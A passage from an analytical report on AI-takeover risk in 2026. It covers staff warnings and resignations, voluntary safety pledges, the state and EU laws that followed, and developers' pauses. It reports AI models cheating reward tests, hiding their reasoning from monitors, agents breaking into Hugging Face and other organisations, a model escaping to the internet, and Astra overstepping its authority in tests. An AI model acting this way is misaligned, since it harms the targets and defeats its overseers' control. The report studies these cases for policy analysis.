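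The chief executive of one company signed the statement and two companies welcomed it, so it was not a staff revolt and could hardly put pressure on them. It may have had more effect on employees. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. In a survey of students by Abdalla and colleagues, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but respondents thought that only 1% of their field felt that way. A public statement could help close such a gap. An engineer who believes she is the only worried person in the office will probably keep quiet, and a list of signatures from hundreds of her colleagues would show her that she is wrong.

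### Resignations over risk

People who left OpenAI over safety concerns founded Anthropic, as *‘Gambling with our lives’* by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman points out. No other departures over risk have had such large consequences, and people still argue about whether those consequences were good. The founders created a developer that takes the danger more seriously than most, but they also gave OpenAI another competitor.

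Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. By June 2025 at least ten people, some of them senior managers, had left leading AI companies over fears about the technology, according to an Axios count cited in Holod's *СМИ* (2025). Axios (2026) reported more departures and public warnings in February 2026. Those who left included an Anthropic researcher who did so partly to write poetry. Fortune (2026) notes that before Coxon, people who resigned publicly had mostly criticised OpenAI.

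These numbers are small for companies that employ thousands of people. Quiet departures would add to them, but nobody outside the companies can count those.

Coxon's resignation got far more attention than the others. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI and urged researchers not to put their heads down on the grounds that "it's happening anyway". Some coverage said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His own claims were more cautious than the headlines. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win would do later. On CNN he said that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's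 *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, hoped warnings about AI's risks would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who wants America to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the industry needed guardrails.

It is harder to find a decision by a developer that Coxon changed. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, so he already held much the same view when he called for the industry to slow down, four days after the resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing of that call or the size of its audience. We would need drafts or emails from before and after 8 September to show that Coxon had a larger effect.

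### Staff who think new models are unsafe to release

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main concerns. One is that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, can learn to cheat. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and some give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

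According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some staff thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when that was costly.

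Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. LinkedIn showed about 16,000 employees at OpenAI and Anthropic combined that summer, and people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more alarmed than their colleagues. The Axios report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but not of how many people were on each side.

Amodei confirmed part of the story a week later, when he wrote that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Employees may have persuaded executives to delay, but the test results that frightened employees would also have frightened the executives, who might have made the same decision if nobody had complained.

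Politicians could also use the report. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, as saying Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Sworn testimony would be much better evidence than anonymous quotations, because the witnesses would be named and other employees could contradict them.

### Does awareness change what an engineer does?

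Everything so far assumes that an engineer who knows about a danger will act differently from one who doesn't. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a version of this assumption experimentally in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional body whose code of ethics is supposed to guide decisions about software.

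Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to report a problem or how much user data to collect. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals.

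The experiment had only about 50 professionals in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a difference of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder, and the code probably adds little.

A second finding is more encouraging for people who issue warnings. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an inspection. Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 were willing. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 would have written the software.

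This suggests that a news story about a real disaster may influence engineers more than a list of principles. But McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may be more scrupulous anyway. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews research on software development, also cautions that the sample was very small. Students who knew about Volkswagen also knew that the company had been caught and had paid billions. People who warn about AI takeover have no comparable outcome to cite, though the break-in at Hugging Face may come to play a similar role.

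Nobody seems to have published a similar randomised test on people who build AI models, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show half of a group of machine-learning engineers an account of the Hugging Face break-in and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone whether they would approve the release of a model with ambiguous test results.

Even then, the answers would only describe intentions. McNamara and colleagues asked about imaginary situations partly because people in their pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss ethical decisions of their own. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers had the same limitation. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying so in a survey carries no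 risk, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning.

Abdalla and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by comparing students' concerns with the companies they had applied to. If a student had applied to a company linked to a concern they had expressed, the researchers described what the company had done and asked whether this changed the student's decision. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said the salary and prestige mattered more. Others said every large company did such things, or that they would need to know more about the particular job.

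Students' stated concerns are a poor guide to where they will apply, and the 55% may include people who applied again the following week. Developers could learn more from their own hiring records, which show the offers candidates received, the reasons they gave for refusing and the jobs they took instead.

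## Developers' safety promises and the laws that followed

An engineer who objects to a risky training run is in a stronger position if her company has already publicly promised not to attempt it. Developers have made many such promises since 2023, often at a government's request. Companies could break most of these promises without penalty, and several have since weakened theirs. Laws in California and the European Union now make some of the promises compulsory, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws limits how fast AI systems may improve.

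### What makes a promise binding

A promise restrains a developer if it states a threshold, names the safeguard required beyond it, lets someone else check compliance, and sets a penalty for breaking it. A promise to "take security seriously" does none of these things. A developer could instead promise that once a model can break into a bank's network unaided, the company will store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where no employee acting alone can copy them. An outside auditor would test the model and the storage every three months, and the company would pay the state $50 million if it broke its promise.

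A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no penalty except bad publicity. Even that requires somebody to read the company's documents, notice the breach and persuade other people to care, so the strength of a voluntary promise depends on how much attention it gets.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised to test their models for dangers including cyber-attacks, biological weapons and autonomous control of other systems, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

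The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Most of the promised safeguards were vague, nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered every question separately, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple got 13%.

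These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent security that had published nothing about it would have scored zero. The scoring was generous in other ways. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies had no models that made either and mostly got the points automatically.

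Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, which matters for takeover because a stolen model can be run without its developer's safeguards. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The company scores fit the lower figure. Eleven companies got none of the three points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each. Amazon and Google scored lower than those three, so they must have got one each. The total is eight points out of 48, or 17%.

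The study can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell their models. The promises are more likely to have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, since that brought little obvious commercial benefit. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies did differently because of it.

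### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. On paper, this was much stronger than the White House commitments because it required a threshold and a response to crossing it. But each company chose its own threshold and could move it later, and a company that never published a framework faced no penalty.

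Frameworks have changed what some companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

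The most recent comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on public information, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is 4.0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

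For safety frameworks alone, the grades ranged from B- to F. For existential safety, the category closest to takeover, the best grade was D+ and six of the nine companies failed. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral considered the method unsuitable for a company that lets users download and modify its models. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its idea of adequate safety is stricter than most companies'. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened previous commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". This finding depends less on the institute's own standard, because it compares companies with their earlier promises.

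### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which many people regarded as the model for other companies' frameworks. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until the safeguards were in place.

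Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March and the safeguards will not be ready until September. Anthropic's old rule would have required it to stop training more powerful models for those six months, but the new rule lets it continue if a rival is two months behind. That exception covers most cases likely to arise, since Amodei wrote in November that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

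Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company would leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone. Anthropic also argued that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place, such as security against attacks by the best-resourced governments, and that governments had not stepped in as it had hoped in 2023.

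Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had read a draft. He welcomed the new reports, but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Others objected, more basically, that rivals already existed in 2023. Anthropic made the pledge knowing that it might have to stop while others carried on, and a promise to stop only when stopping does the company little harm adds little to what it would do anyway.

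The critics are right that the old pledge was worth more if Anthropic would have kept it. If Anthropic would have broken it, the weaker promise was at least more honest, and people outside the company were better off knowing where it stood. Anthropic's leaders dropped the pledge because they expected competitors to keep developing AI, not for lack of attention to the risk of catastrophe, which they had been warning about for years. The company still chose to delay a training run in November, though none of its published rules required it to.

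### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Having an auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody was responsible for checking compliance. But the accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its word could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). At the end of November, the accord was two months old, too new for a study like that of Wang and colleagues.

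### What the laws require

Governments can add the part that voluntary promises lack, a penalty. The main laws on the most capable models are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Applies to | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Broadly the same | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
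| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks, test for them, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

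California's law makes a voluntary framework legally binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published rules. The law doesn't specify how strict those rules must be. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could drop its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. A million-dollar fine is also very small for a company with tens of billions in revenue. The European fine is far larger, and European officials can judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce a risk, as well as whether it has followed its own rules.

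State AI laws often have nothing to do with AI takeover. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Because these rules apply to employers, they give AI developers no reason to train their next models differently.

The laws have probably changed company practice less than the table suggests. The largest developers had published frameworks before California required them. The laws added deadlines for reporting incidents and legal risk for companies that ignore their own rules. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

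Public concern helped produce these laws but did not determine what they require. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, when millions of people were using such a model. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that several large AI companies had opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which was less strict and much easier for developers to accept.

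A bill in Utah failed despite local support. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to the chamber that the bill was "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters evidently didn't hold the bill against him, though they may have had other reasons to support him.

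### Federal law after the midterms

In early December 2026 the United States had no federal law that required developers to test their most capable models or to stop training them. Much of the argument in Washington had been about preemption, or letting federal law override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order is not a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group that thinks the president has no power to override the states this way.

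Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two, so the result can't show that anyone voted out of concern about AI takeover.

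Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light rules. It could also mean that no bill passes.

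The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Its sponsors included Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from developers of the largest models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas. Trahan's revision, outlined on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. The revision would also require companies to disclose, and submit to audit, any work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes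 when Lau and colleagues described them.

The technology industry would prefer one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small businesses. Fiefia replied that states could test different approaches while Congress dealt with catastrophic risks. He also criticized a proposal to freeze state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

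### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for limits on their own industry. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
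3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before developers could use it to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait.
5. The government could stop a developer from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds if its safety and security had not improved to match.

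Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the third principle to bank supervision, where examiners work on site, and describes the second and fifth together as close to a licence to train. Under the plan, someone would check compliance, and the government could punish violations severely by halting a company's most important project. The essay leaves open where the thresholds would be and which safeguards would be good enough, and how much the law restrained companies would depend on those details.

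Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His modeling assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he stresses that the figures are very uncertain. He supports the first three principles, but he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. American developers don't have that long a lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts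 and Lawmakers Warn*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, that would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

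They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average probability that a model gives to the word that comes next in a text. A model that gives the right word a 10% chance on average has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise but a poor basis for a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold.

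OpenAI's plan also names nobody to enforce it. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on shared standards, but they don't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The plan is therefore closer to the voluntary commitments made in Seoul than to a binding law.

Both companies say they can't safely slow down alone. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown if it were sure the others would not take advantage. A law could give them that assurance, at least within the United States.

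In June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests for loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The wave of attention in September therefore doesn't explain why he wants regulation, though it may have mattered more to his audience. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for legislation to growing public concern as well as the Democratic victories.

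### Are the companies writing rules to suit themselves?

Within hours of Amodei's essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, responded with a charge of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply with such rules, so established developers would write them and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

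Anthropic has interests at stake. It had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, and investors might pay more for them if rivals needed a government's permission to catch up. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI supports the same bills.

But much of Amodei's plan is a strange choice for a company trying to protect its position. The rules would apply to the most capable models, so a small company that builds products on someone else's model would escape most of them. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. The waiting period applies to models that are much more capable than existing ones, so it would mainly delay the leading developer. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even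 when they have followed the rules. An established company seeking only an advantage would oppose both, as much of the industry has opposed letting states pass stricter laws.

The charge is more convincing about how the rules would work in practice. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only a few companies today, but as computing gets cheaper, in a few years it could cover newcomers that pose much less danger than the leaders. The regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies it would supervise. The licensed testers could also be too lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. Congress could avoid that problem in AI by having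 the regulator assign the testers and bill the companies.

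## Delays, pauses and withheld models

No law in force in 2026 limited how fast AI could improve, so the developers that slowed down that year did so voluntarily. At least seven times, a company postponed or stopped some of its training or kept a model from the public, which had been rare in earlier years. Five questions help to compare the cases: what the company held back, what reason it gave, what it lost by the delay, whether outsiders could check, and whether rivals followed. In the table, a rival counts as following if it held back something similar within a few months, even if its reasons were different.

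| Case | What the company held back | Reason | Cost | Could outsiders check? | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, for nine months | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Very little | Partly, by testing smaller versions | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release, for about a week | Possible help with biological weapons | A few days in a close race | No | No sign of it |
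| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Partly, because selected outsiders used it | Partly: OpenAI later restricted its Astra model's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training for two weeks, its largest planned run, and much of its work on Astra | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Training time, plus 20% more computing power for monitoring | No | Anthropic paused some training that summer |
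| Anthropic, August 2026 | Higher-risk training, for several weeks | Alignment and security, after its models broke into three organisations | Not disclosed | No | OpenAI also paused |
| Meta, Muse, by September 2026 | Release of a model | Safety and security | Not disclosed | No | OpenAI shelved a release that month |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model reached the internet without permission | 11 days | Partly, but nobody outside had verified the repairs | No sign of it |
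| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | The model overstepped its authority in tests | A major product launch | No | Anthropic later held back general releases |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Higher standards, with no incident | Six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff | Hardly | Google did not |

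### Warnings without a pause

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built and published their own copy. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it wasn't selling GPT-2, and OpenAI's concern was misuse rather than takeover. Amodei led the research team that built the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats GPT-2 as the first of many frightening announcements that also served as publicity.

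The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, but no leading developer stopped. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July. The next day Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new developer, xAI.

Anthropic's staff were worried about AI in 2023. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes them deliberately training a model to deceive its users so they could test whether standard methods would remove the deception. The company's fear of AI was a reason to keep building advanced models, because it believed it had to build them to learn how to make them safe.

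Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In his view, the models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but he now also wants time to protect model weights from theft, and a company could have spent six months of 2023 on that without having a dangerous model to study.

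The first publicly known delay of a Claude model over a specific danger came in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he ordered more tests while rivals were preparing their own launches and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. Amodei called the decision painful even though the delay lasted only a few days, so the delays of 2026 were a real change.

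Companies also postpone models for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by November Amodei said only that it would arrive at some point. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports no safety reason for the delay and notes that OpenAI and Google were having trouble with their own new models.

### Models kept from the public

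Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because it judged the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses too dangerous for general release. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview was perhaps the most emblematic example of how dangerous AI had become, with risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Organisations with access could judge the model's hacking ability, but they couldn't check how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic had been. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

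Keeping a model from the public mainly prevents misuse. It does less to prevent a takeover, because the developer can still use the model internally, for example to build the next one. The OpenAI model that escaped in July had not been released, as Heath (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had more to do with takeover risk. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Such a model can be dangerous even if everyone who uses it means well. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch over the problem, but outsiders can't tell how serious it was because OpenAI ran the tests itself.

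Mark Zuckerberg disclosed even less about Meta's delay. He said in mid-September that the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which could mean anything from a model that resists its operators to one that leaks customers' data. He also implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

### Pauses after incidents

On 18 August, about five weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It had also postponed the largest training run it had ever planned until it could check that the resulting model would behave as expected, and put much of the work on Astra, its next major model, on hold. Early in August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might cross the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and its safety framework required stronger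 safeguards before that work could continue. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) adds that a new system for spotting suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes would need 20% more computing power.

OpenAI's safety framework seems to have contributed to the slowdown, because it set a threshold and a consequence for reaching it before anyone knew which model would do so. But the break-in happened within weeks of a model reaching the threshold, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the slowdown each event caused.

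OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays the Guardian. The Insider also notes that the decision came a week after Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that AI companies stop development, but that is when OpenAI announced the pause, which must have started earlier. If training had already stopped for two weeks and resumed by 18 August, it stopped no later than 4 August, about a week before Sanders wrote, so his letter can't have caused the pause. The employees' statement of 28 July could have, though by then the company had known for eight days that its own agents were behind the break-in.

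The slowdown disrupted OpenAI's engineering work but was short. Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so their engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A senior safety manager said in August that things were very far from back to normal. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

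On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company. It then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause closely followed the incident, and the repairs addressed the same kind of failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks later. It also reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring and had not verified its fixes.

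At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A month later it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests. The earliest intrusion dated from April, but Anthropic disclosed the intrusions only after the break-in at Hugging Face had become news. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had noticed them until the news about OpenAI prompted someone to look. Publicity about one company's failure may lead others to discover their own incidents, which they must do before they can pause in response.

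### Amodei's first essay on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that developers had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought every developer should treat the break-in as if it had happened to them, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

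The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and he didn't delay anything that day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

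He hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and thought developers could greatly reduce the danger if they spent that time on alignment. A company that paused alone for a few weeks could not gain that much time.

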